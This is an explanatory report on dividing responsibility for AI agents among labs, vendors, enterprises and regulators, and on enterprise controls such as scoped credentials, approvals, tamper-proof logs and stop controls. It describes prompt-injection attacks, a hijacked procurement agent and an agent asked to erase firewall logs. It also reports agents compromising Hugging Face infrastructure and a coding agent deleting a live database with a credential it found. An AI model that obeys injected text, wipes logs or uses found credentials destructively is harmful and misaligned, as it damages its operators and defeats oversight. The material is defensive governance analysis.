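# Who is responsible for controlling AI agents inside and outside an organisation: labs, regulators and enterprises

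## What an AI agent is, who stands behind it, and what responsibility means

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a payment account. Because an agent works through accounts and connections to other computers, its mistakes can harm the firm that runs it or people outside that firm. Usually one organisation has trained the model, another has connected it to the tools and a third has put it to work. Which of them should have stopped a mistake and which should pay for the damage are separate questions, though people often use the word "responsible" for both.

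Agents are no longer rare in large companies. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures are self-reported, so they leave out agents that employees run without telling anyone.

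### How an agent acts

An AI agent can take actions, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding agents that employees run without permission, sets three conditions for software to count as an agent: it connects to a language model (an AI model that generates text), it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a browser or the file system. A commercial coding assistant meets all three conditions, and so does a homemade script of a few dozen lines.

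*Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to make the bank transfer that the user emailed Alice about. A control program sends the model this request and a record of everything done so far. The model outputs a tool call, perhaps a search of the mailbox. The control program runs the search, adds the email to the record and sends the record back to the model. The model then outputs a call to the bank, with an amount and an account number. The control program makes the transfer and records the bank's reply. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete.

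Engineers call the control program a harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the harness from the scaffold, which is the extra software that gives the model access to particular tools and services. The paper cites Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples of harnesses. The harness, scaffold, memory, accounts and hosting together make up the agent platform. The company that trained the model or a software vendor may supply the platform, or the firm that uses the agent may build its own.

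The platform makes the transfer with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that gives an agent access to a system, and the model has no direct access to the bank. *Agentao* (2026), a design for an agent platform, makes this separation its central rule. The model may propose an action, and the platform determines whether to execute it and under what constraints. Whoever runs the platform can therefore block a bad proposal before it is carried out. Each proposal also carries a fixed identifier, so an investigator can later match the permission decision to the result.

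Some tools have effects, such as transfers and deletions, while others only gather information. Tools that only gather information also carry risk, because whatever they read goes back into the model's input. An email, for example, may contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction, and the agent's next action may then be what the email's author wanted. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

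Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an employer's responsibility for staff is a poor guide to responsibility for AI agents. They point out that the user sets the goal, while the agent selects the means, may change them as information comes in, and may recruit other AI systems to help. An agent built elsewhere may also have a different risk tolerance from its user's, and the difference is hard to detect. A manager also cannot find out what went wrong by asking the agent, because the model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may have no connection with what caused the action.

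### The parties

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. An AI lab trained the general-purpose model the agent runs on. A platform vendor supplied the software that connects the model to order records and a payment account. The retailer is the enterprise, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority. Users, who may be the retailer's staff or customers, give the agent its tasks. An outsider is a person or organisation that is affected by the agent but has no contract with whoever built or runs it. One example is the owner of a small website that the agent overloads while checking delivery addresses. Regulators set duties for some of these parties and check whether they meet them.

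One company can occupy several of these positions. A lab that sells a finished agent is also the platform vendor, and a lab that uses agents internally is also an enterprise.

"The deployer is responsible" can refer to two different companies, depending on who wrote it. The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name the provider, and whoever uses the system under its own authority the deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies those definitions and notes that they leave out people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use, and they call the retailer in the example the user.

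The list of parties deliberately leaves out the agent. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. An agent can therefore have tasks but no legal duties, and nobody can sue it. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) similarly argue in *Deviant Machines* that an agent controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct, so every safety measure aimed at the model is a duty of some organisation.

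### Four duties under one word

"The retailer is responsible for its agent" can mean that the retailer must prevent harm by limiting what the agent can do and watching what it does. It can also mean that the retailer must answer for the agent by explaining what happened and showing that somebody had charge of each safeguard. The accountable party for a safeguard is the one party that must answer for it, whoever does the work. A third meaning is that the retailer must pay under what lawyers call liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Sometimes "responsible" refers to supervising, or checking that others do their part, which is mostly a regulator's job, though an enterprise also supervises its vendors.

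Porter and colleagues divide responsibility differently. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they distinguish causal responsibility, role responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility. Preventing and supervising are role responsibilities, and paying is a matter of legal liability. Answering for harm is closest to moral responsibility, although a company can also assign it to someone by appointment. Causal responsibility is a fact about events, not a duty. They suggest that an actor is a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the harm. The lab, the vendor, the retailer and an employee who approved the payment could all meet that test for a single mistaken refund, so establishing who caused it seldom settles who should pay.

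The organisation that has to pay for harm may not be the one that could have prevented it, even when everyone behaves well. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, summarises the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which has drafted a statement of how the private law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. On that view, a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even though the trust took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. This helps the patient, who has one obvious body to claim against, but the trust's liability does not mean that it could have prevented the fault.

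The reverse also happens, when the person nearest the accident absorbs liability that others share. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They don't dispute that the safety driver was negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, although investigators had documented engineering failures at the company. An employee who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty attached to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a retailer asked one clerk to check several hundred refunds an hour, the duty would be clear but not achievable.

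### Three settings

Who can carry out these duties depends heavily on where the agent acts and on who runs it.

In the simplest case, an enterprise's agent works only within the enterprise's own systems. The refund agent reads the retailer's order database and issues credits from the retailer's account. The retailer created the accounts the agent uses, sets their permissions and can close them. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Evgeny Zaretskov, chief security officer at SOFTSWISS, argues that a company remains accountable when it uses an agent because it selected the system, connected it and set its authority. This argument is persuasive for permissions but less so for the model's training, which the retailer did not do and cannot inspect.

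The organisational boundary separates the systems and accounts an organisation administers from those it does not. The same agent might cross it to log in to a courier's portal, fill in a form on a public website or negotiate with a supplier's agent. Each side then holds part of the control and part of the evidence. With the courier, for example, the retailer can still restrict what its agent sends out, but the courier sets the permissions on its own portal and keeps the records of what happened there.

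Some agents act on the open internet with no enterprise behind them, but they have little else in common. A lab testing an agent has ample resources and every means of watching it, yet Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that in July 2026 agents drawn from an OpenAI research model compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A private person may run a commercial assistant or an open-source agent such as OpenClaw with no security department and, if the use is personal, outside the AI Act's definition of a deployer. A criminal will ignore any legal duties. Both private people and criminals can also use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can run it without the lab, and the lab then has no account to suspend.

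### What each party can know and control

It is fair to expect a party to prevent only what it can know about and control. Reed and colleagues trace this principle to Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has the knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. An outsider usually has neither before an agent arrives. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that even if an outsider could easily have blocked the agent, this does not by itself create a duty to do so.

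The principle can still make someone responsible when nobody could have predicted a language model's particular output. Fraser and Suzor look for the hazard in the surrounding arrangements, that is, what the system allows, where people use it and how organisations have set it up. Fraser's *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* gives the example of companion chatbots. No developer could foresee the exact message that encouraged a user to self-harm, but some companies marketed these products to people in poor mental health or made them available to children, and the risk of emotional dependence was plain. Similarly, the retailer cannot predict which refund its agent will get wrong, but it can foresee that an agent with no spending limit will eventually make an expensive mistake, and it can set a limit.

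Knowledge is split along the supply chain in a way that hinders prevention. Reed and colleagues write that labs know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use them. The firm using the agent knows the use best but may never hear of weaknesses the lab has already found. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) partly explains this split by noting that developers of older, single-task systems know the final use and often work with their customers on the system, whereas many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible for its developer to foresee.

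In the refund example, the lab might know that its model sometimes follows instructions hidden in pasted text. The retailer knows that its refund requests come from strangers. Either fact alone looks manageable. Only someone who knows both can see that a stranger could hide instructions in a refund request and the model might follow them.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why such knowledge fails to reach the firm that needs it: suppliers keep it confidential, they don't know they have created a risk, or the risk comes from how several suppliers' components interact and appears only in use. Better disclosure would help when suppliers are withholding information, but it can do little about interactions that no supplier has observed. To find those, somebody has to test the assembled agent where it will be used.

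Experts nonetheless place the most responsibility on labs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave developers of general-purpose models median ratings of "highly" to "primarily" responsible for mitigating nearly all of 24 risks. They rated governance bodies similarly high, and thought that affected people lacked the means to reduce the risks themselves. Lemieux and Abouzeid also assign the main preventive duty to developers in most of the incidents they examine. Neither result applies directly to the retailer, because the experts rated AI risks in general, and the incidents come largely from training and testing, where labs built the environment or ran the agent. Both are better evidence that labs are responsible for their models and their own experiments than that they are responsible for a customer's refund limits.

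*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have, in some settings, shifted risk management onto end-users, who then have duties without the practical control to perform them. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose shared responsibilities instead, because no actor has complete control or a complete overview, but many have some, and each can owe duties in proportion. A vendor that notices a model misreading refund emails can warn its customers even though it cannot retrain the model. Whether liability law can resolve such overlaps after an accident remains uncertain, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), partly because harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices.

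Tying duty to knowledge can discourage a firm from monitoring its agent closely, because monitoring produces evidence that the firm knew of a problem, and a firm that barely monitors can plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues expect regulated firms to prefer ignorance where information arrives too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish blame. The principle therefore has to cover what a party could reasonably have found out from its position, including from records it chose not to keep.

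## How shared-responsibility frameworks divide the work

Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider faced divided control well before AI agents existed. The customer can't guard the building that houses the machines, and the provider can't choose the customer's passwords. Cloud providers therefore publish lists of who is responsible for what, which the industry calls shared-responsibility models. Microsoft and an industry coalition have since extended these lists to AI.

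### The cloud model

The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, distinguishes security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS secures the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that lets many customers share one physical machine, while the customer secures whatever it puts in the cloud.

The division of responsibility depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual server from AWS has to install the operating system's security updates, maintain its own applications and configure the firewall. If the customer rents only storage, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer has to classify its data, choose among encryption options and set permissions.

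AWS uses the term "shared controls" for tasks that both it and the customer carry out. The name is a little misleading, because each does the task separately for its own part of the system. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, while the customer patches its own operating system and applications.

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* uses the industry's usual labels for the same division. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and runs everything on them. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer brings its own application. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider runs the application too, but the customer is still responsible for its data, user accounts, staff devices and settings.

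Microsoft's framework for AI has three layers: the platform that hosts the model, the application that connects it to data and other software, and the way people use the application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products such as its own Copilot, because these leave them with the least responsibility. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice does follow from the framework.

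Under Microsoft's framework, Microsoft and its customers share responsibility for handling prompt injection. The platform layer needs a safety system that filters harmful instructions, and Microsoft builds one into its own services. But it tells customers that they remain accountable for mitigating prompt injection. A retailer running a refund agent on Microsoft's platform would get a filter but would still have to deal with any harmful instructions it missed.

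### CoSAI's layers, roles and matrix

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that writes security guidance. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, is based on the rule that each component of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. To apply the rule, an organisation breaks its system into parts until each part has one owner. CoSAI (2026) names Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors in its announcement, so several AI suppliers helped write the framework's division of responsibility.

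CoSAI sorts the parts of an AI system into five layers. The business and usage layer covers company policy and industry regulation, and the information layer covers data, including what an agent may read and remember. The application layer is the software around the model. The two layers below it are the platform layer, which runs the model, and the model-provider layer, which covers training and supplying it.

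There are eight roles. An enterprise usually fills two of them: the governance role, which sets rules and tracks risks, and the user role. The application developer builds the software, and the agentic platform provider supplies the tools and runtime that let a model plan and act. The model provider is normally the AI lab. The other three roles supply data, serve the model's outputs and run the infrastructure.

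The appendix reduces the eight roles to five columns. CoSAI marks each column as accountable, responsible (which in charts of this kind normally means doing the work), supporting or not involved. Three of the appendix's matrices cover twelve components of an enterprise system, and each component has exactly one accountable party.

| Column in CoSAI's matrices | Components for which it is accountable |
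|---|---|
| Model provider | Content filtering; model safety and security; model auditability; fine-tuning |
| Cloud or platform provider | Computing infrastructure |
| Agentic provider | None |
| Application developer | Application design; plugins and data connections; application safety systems; integration security |
| End user or organisation | User training; usage policy; identity and access management |

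If the retailer buys its refund application from a vendor, it is accountable for three of the twelve components. If its own engineers write the application, the retailer is also the application developer and is accountable for seven. In a fourth matrix, which covers employees' own use of outside AI services, the organisation is accountable for four of the five components, including detecting unapproved tools.

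CoSAI's treatment of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, is harder to defend. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on its past refund decisions, the model provider would still be accountable under the matrix, even though it might never have seen those decisions. By contrast, CoSAI makes organisations that host a model themselves fully accountable for the model's behaviour.

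### Prompt injection, layer by layer

In CoSAI's worked example, a prompt injection attack gets past a customer-facing chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties.

The model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. These duties are different because a provider can document a weakness without removing it. The cloud or platform provider is accountable for protections such as keeping customers' processes apart. This separation limits how far the damage spreads, but it does not stop the chatbot from accessing the enterprise's own database.

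The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, for checking inputs and for controlling access to data. CoSAI holds that these controls should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. Access control matters most here, because even a completely deceived chatbot cannot leak records it has no permission to read. The deploying organisation has to classify the data and decide which of it the chatbot may use, and the developer enforces that decision. The organisation also has to maintain a procedure for incidents.

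This division lets the parties ask which control failed instead of arguing about whose fault the incident was. It works well if, say, the organisation allowed access only to order numbers but the developer connected the entire customer database. It helps less if every control met its specification and the attack still succeeded. The model provider may have published the weakness, the filter may have caught most attacks, and the chatbot may have had a legitimate reason to read the record. Four owners could then each show they had done their job. The remaining risk probably belongs to the organisation, since CoSAI's governance role includes setting acceptable levels of risk, but the example does not cover this case.

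Another table in the appendix lists who is responsible for each kind of text that goes into the model. The customer is always responsible for what its users type and, on rented infrastructure, for everything else except the model's built-in safety prompts. With finished software, the application developer handles most of the list. But for documents that a system on a managed platform retrieves, the entry is "Shared". It is unfortunate that no single party is responsible for these documents, because injected instructions can reach an agent through them.

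### Who is accountable for tool use

Unlike a chatbot, an agent with a payment tool can send money, so it needs to be clear who is responsible for the safety of tool use. CoSAI gives the agentic platform provider "primary" responsibility for safety controls around tool execution and the application developer "supporting" responsibility. If "primary" means accountable, this conflicts with the matrices, where the agentic provider has only a supporting role in all twelve components. The application developer is accountable for the components closest to tool execution, which are plugins, integration security and application safety systems.

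Splitting the task into smaller parts, each with one owner, would remove the conflict. CoSAI does some of this elsewhere in the appendix, where agentic providers implement the permission system, application developers set the access boundaries, and organisations define the business rules. If the refund agent had a limit of $200 per payment, the platform vendor would be responsible for ensuring that the permission system enforces a limit, the developer for applying it to the payment tool, and the retailer for choosing $200. But a company that read only the role descriptions would still find two parties named and no clear answer about which is responsible.

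Responsibility for an agent's overall behaviour is harder to divide. CoSAI grades agents from L0 to L5. L0 agents only provide information, while L5 agents make decisions across several domains and people review those decisions afterwards. The user or organisation is accountable for what the agent does at L0 and L1, and the application developer is accountable at L2 and L3. At L4 and L5, the agentic provider "assumes shared accountability" with the developer, so the rule of one accountable party does not hold for the most autonomous agents. CoSAI advises organisations to get contractual clauses from agentic providers at L5, so the companies have to negotiate how to divide accountability.

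The grades also give organisations an incentive to reduce human oversight. If a clerk approves each refund, the agent is at L2. If the retailer has the clerk handle only exceptions, the agent moves to L4 and the platform vendor becomes jointly accountable for the agent's behaviour, even if the vendor had no say in the change. CoSAI limits this effect by keeping the organisation accountable for the agent's boundaries and for the means of intervening, so the retailer should still answer for removing the approval step.

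CoSAI applies the same division to a financial firm whose agent negotiates supplier contracts. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the guardrails, and the firm for the business rules and for deciding when a person must step in. CoSAI says the firm should decide before deployment who is responsible if the agent accepts terms that nobody authorised. This is sound advice, but the three-way division doesn't establish which party that should be.

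### What experts and companies expect

CoSAI assigns much of the responsibility to the enterprise, while the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assign much more of it to labs and governments.

The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. Its three online rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

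For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). A score counted as a consensus only if at least 90 percent of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent matched it. The high ratings for labs and governance bodies were medians of 4 or 5. Affected people received 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts rated them among the most vulnerable.

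A score of 5 is hard to interpret because the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert might give labs a 5 because they have the best engineers, because their models contribute to the harm or because they owe the public a duty. These reasons would justify different rules. The scale also allowed two actors to be "primarily" responsible for the same risk, which CoSAI's rule forbids for a component. The researchers warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility is spread over many actors and none of them ends up holding it.

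The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk do not expect the public to protect itself, but it can't establish who ought to be accountable. The researchers describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values. Their example is whether infrastructure providers should answer for harm from interacting AI systems, which depends partly on how much weight one gives to distant causes and would not be resolved by more data. The researchers also did not ask which safeguards work, which a regulator would need to know before turning a high score into a duty. Some experts nominated themselves, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

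Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports a discussion, funded by Google's charitable arm, among people from industry, government and academia in Singapore. Developers wanted to sell their models without much liability for what deployers did with them, and to protect their trade secrets. Deployers wanted to avoid liability for things they could not control, and many needed detailed information from developers because regulators often address the deployer directly.

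Participants compared a model to a raw material and to a manufactured component. A supplier of raw materials is responsible for their general soundness but has limited liability for particular uses. If a lab is more like a component maker, an injured consumer might trace the fault back through the production line to the lab. Which comparison fits depends on how much the lab's design affects the final product and whether only the lab knows about the flaws.

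For the refund agent, each comparison fits a different fault. The lab resembles a component maker when the fault is in how the model treats instructions hidden in an email, because the lab's training shapes that behaviour and the lab knows the training best. The lab has no part in setting the refund limit. Participants also compared developers, especially those that release open-source models, to universities, which are not responsible for what their graduates do. This comparison is weak because an agent, unlike a graduate, cannot be sued.

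Norhashim's summary table gives both developers and deployers the job of finding gaps between their responsibilities. It makes sense for both to look, but neither is accountable if a gap goes unnoticed. Contracts could assign that accountability, although he notes that a deployer with few developers to choose from may be unable to negotiate the terms.

### Outsiders and interacting agents

All these allocations suit companies that have contracts with one another. A cloud customer accepts its provider's terms, and CoSAI expects organisations to write the responsibility matrices into their vendor contracts. But the owner of the small website that the refund agent overloads has no contract with any of these companies.

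An outsider whose web pages an agent reads has no column in CoSAI's matrices. The closest of the eight roles is data provider, which CoSAI defines to include anyone who supplies the data a model works on while in use. Her pages fit that definition, but CoSAI's examples are data marketplaces and companies that license datasets, so it surely did not have her in mind. If she did count as a data provider, she would be responsible for quality control and would gain no protection. Norhashim's table also omits outsiders. The Delphi study includes them as "affected stakeholders", but it only rates their position and gives nobody a specific task on their behalf.

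CoSAI has a good reply to this objection. Its framework allocates controls and expressly leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and governance policy. At the business layer, the enterprise must ensure that its AI systems comply with the law, including any legal duty towards strangers, and the resulting requirements pass down to its suppliers. CoSAI also expects platform providers to offer rate limiting, which could protect the website even though its owner appears nowhere in the framework. A retailer that had filled in the matrices could quickly tell the owner who was able to stop the agent.

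This reply is persuasive where the law already protects her and she can find out whose agent it was. Where the law does not protect her, the enterprise decides whether the matrix includes a control that benefits only outsiders.

The matrices also assume that the components don't change during a task. A server's operating system stays the same until somebody changes it, so a company can list it once and update the list when needed. But an agent may pick up new tools or bring in other AI systems in the middle of a task. CoSAI asks organisations to review the autonomy grade of agents at L3 and above every quarter, which is far too infrequent to catch a component that exists for ten minutes.

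Harm can also come from two firms' agents interacting. Suppose the retailer's agent orders stock from a supplier's agent, the delivery is late, and the retailer's agent sends a query about it. The supplier's agent processes the query as a new order and books a courier. The retailer's agent cancels the mistaken order and sends the query again, which leads to another booking. Each message is within its sender's limits, but the courier makes thirty trips for goods that do not exist. Both firms may have an accountable party for every component they listed, but no one is accountable for the exchange between the agents because neither firm listed it.

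Under CoSAI's closest provision, information passed between agents should face the same controls as data that comes directly from users. The agentic platform provider should supply those controls and the application developer should configure them. If both firms did this, each agent would treat the other's messages with caution, and a cap on repeated orders might break the loop. But the two firms have separate developers and perhaps separate platform providers, each responsible only for its own end, so no one is responsible for the exchange as a whole. CoSAI expects AI systems that span organisations to involve more shared responsibility and more complex coordination, but it doesn't set out a procedure for managing them.

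Firms that trade regularly with each other could fill this gap by adding the exchange to both matrices and naming which firm must halt it when something goes wrong. The retailer cannot make that arrangement with every website its agent visits.

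## What an enterprise controls inside its own systems

An enterprise doesn't need anyone else's agreement to restrict an agent inside its own systems, and most of the controls it can use are older than AI agents. The fullest official guide to applying them is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. The guide advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent arguably already goes beyond that advice, which makes its controls more important.

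Formal standards are further behind. The US standards body NIST plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI in a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use that term for AI. The project proposes separate versions for single agents and groups of agents, but as of October 2026 the only draft outline on its page covers predictive AI. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments on agent identity, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

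### Enforced limits and instructions

The retailer could cap refunds at $200 per order by writing the cap into the agent's instructions, or by setting the payment system to reject anything larger from the agent's account. The model processes a written instruction as text, along with the customer's request and whatever else the agent has read. Models usually follow such instructions because labs train them to. But the model has to work out whether the instruction applies, and it can get that wrong just as it can get the refund wrong.

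Suppose a customer returns five items from one order, each worth $150. The model may apply the refund cap to each item instead of the whole order and propose refunds of $750. The payment system adds up the refunds on the order and rejects the second one because the total would exceed the cap. It would do the same if a hidden message in the customer's email caused the model to ignore the cap. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber told ITPro that companies should put limits in the systems an agent connects to, since an agent that cannot delete live data won't delete it, however its instructions are worded.

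The consultancy Thoughtworks says that "A prompt is not a control" and adds that controls must be kept where the model has no permission to change them. A cap in a settings file that the agent is allowed to edit is not much better than an instruction.

Enforced limits are also imperfect, because somebody has to express them as rules. The payment system can't check whether a customer deserves a $150 refund, and it will approve a hundred undeserved ones unless the retailer also caps the daily total. Instructions and the model's training still help by making bad proposals less frequent, but Zack Korman, who runs the security firm Embroidery, compares relying on them alone to handling insider threats by hiring only nice people.

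Some safeguards are partly enforced. The cyber agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against company policy before the first agent carries them out. If the platform makes this check compulsory, the first agent can't skip it, but the result still depends on a model's judgment.

### An inventory, and an identity for each agent

The retailer can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about, so the first control is an inventory. The agencies recommend a registry that ties each agent's identity to an authorised role. They also recommend that systems refuse access to any agent or key not on it. Thoughtworks would also put a named person in charge of every agent. The security team can run the registry, but the department that uses an agent has to report when the agent's purpose changes or nobody needs it any more.

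Registries often go out of date, so the agencies advise periodically comparing them with the agents actually running. That comparison may still miss an agent that another agent created for a few minutes, so the agencies also want platforms to block delegation unless it has approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

Each agent also needs its own account. If the refund agent logs in as a clerk, the records will show that the clerk issued the refunds, and the retailer can't suspend the agent without locking out the clerk. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post on agent identity, describes it as already common for people to give their credentials to agents. It recommends giving each agent a unique identity linked to the person or system that operates it.

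The agencies aim their identity advice mainly at developers, because the software has to support separate identities before a customer can use them. A retailer that buys its refund agent should therefore check for this support before signing the contract. Its own staff then have to create the accounts and make sure that no two agents share a key.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

An agent's identity establishes which agent is making a request, and the permissions attached to its credential determine what it may do. The agencies illustrate the danger of overly broad permissions with a hypothetical procurement agent. Its owner saves time by giving it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent, and the records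 look normal because a trusted account took every action.

The same break-in would do less damage if the agent had narrower permissions. The refund agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but not to change a supplier's bank details. Each system's administrators have to set these permissions and review them as the agent's work changes. Teams often grant too much access at the design stage and don't review it later.

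OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, extends the idea from access to autonomy. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes its principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. For example, the retailer might let the agent respond to refund requests but not search old orders for customers who could be owed money, even though both tasks use the same permissions.

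Time limits matter because many credentials work for whoever holds them. NIST notes that people often leave these credentials unprotected in settings files and logs. A credential that expires when the job ends is of little use to someone who finds it later. The agencies also want systems to check permission at every request, since a system that checks only at start-up will keep applying a decision after it is no longer right.

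An enterprise that restricts an agent's credential also has to find and cancel old credentials throughout its systems, including those unrelated to agents. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

### Approved tools and destinations

The next control is a list of the tools an agent may use and the places it may send data. The agent platform or the network blocks everything else. The agencies recommend approving specific versions of each tool, because an update can change what a tool does after somebody has checked it.

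Such a list protects against malicious tools that attackers publish under names similar to those of legitimate ones. It also matters because models choose tools partly based on their descriptions, and the agencies report that persuasively described tools are chosen more often. The agencies recommend a standard description format that leaves out persuasive language.

The engineers who run the platform usually have to maintain the list, and it fails if they let it go out of date or approve tools that can do too much. An approved email tool could send the customer database to anyone unless the retailer also restricts the recipients. A tool that runs code is even harder to limit by name, because it can do almost anything the agent's account allows. What it can do is limited mostly by the account's permissions and the barriers around the machine.

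### Human approval

An enterprise can require a person to approve each costly or irreversible action before the platform carries it out. The agencies give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples, and Cragg adds payments, changes to access and messages to people outside the company. The agencies write that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The reason, as with the refund cap, is that a model that wrongly classifies a deletion as harmless will not request approval either.

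The operator has to maintain the list of actions and give approvers enough time and information to refuse. If the agent asks too often, people stop reading the requests. NIST compares this to a known attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one to make the prompts stop. NIST points to a possible remedy that AI providers are developing, in which a person approves a plan for the task in advance instead of each step.

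Approvers can be misled even when requests are rare. One of the ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is that an agent's confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful. A clerk approving a refund should therefore see the amount, the recipient and the original order from the retailer's own records, as well as the agent's summary.

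### Logs the agent cannot change

Logs let an enterprise find out and prove what an agent did, though they don't prevent the action. Cragg advises recording every action at the system level, in a store the agent can't alter, and checking results against that record instead of the agent's report. If an agent reports that it ran the tests, the log should show whether it did.

The agencies give an example of why the store must be separate. An organisation lets an agent install security updates and gives it broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. If it had no write access to the logs, it could not clean them up. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

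Security staff have to keep the logs running and, more importantly, review them. Agents produce long, repetitive records in which a harmful action is easy to overlook, and some tools act where the enterprise does not monitor. Korman argues that a company has visibility only if it would catch the harmful action, however many logs it keeps. He points out that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' attack on Hugging Face and still missed it.

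### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt agents among the safeguards organisations may need. A stop control should end the running program, cancel the agent's credentials and stop any other agents it has started, rather than just close the agent's window. Jobs the agent has already submitted to other systems may need to be cancelled separately. The operations team has to own this procedure and practise it, because untested steps may leave something running.

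A person is often too slow to use a stop control, so the agencies recommend limiting how much an agent can do in a given time and automatically reducing its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the refund agent normally issues 20 refunds an hour, the payment system could suspend the agent's account at 60 and alert someone.

To undo the agent's work, the retailer needs backups that the agent's credentials can't delete, and staff who have restored data from them at least once. Staff can often return software to an earlier version, but money sent to a stranger may be gone. The less reversible an action is, the more the enterprise has to rely on limits and approvals beforehand.

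### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers arriving to collect cars. The press reports are based on posts by the founder, Jer Crane, who was also preparing a possible legal case, so his account of who shares the blame warrants some caution.

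By his account, the agent was doing a routine task when it hit a credential mismatch. It then sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and nine seconds later both the data and the backups stored with it were gone. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent used a token it had found elsewhere in the system, and that nothing limited what the token could do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) instead reports that PocketOS gave the agent access to Railway through a key. In both versions, the agent had access to a credential that let it delete the live database.

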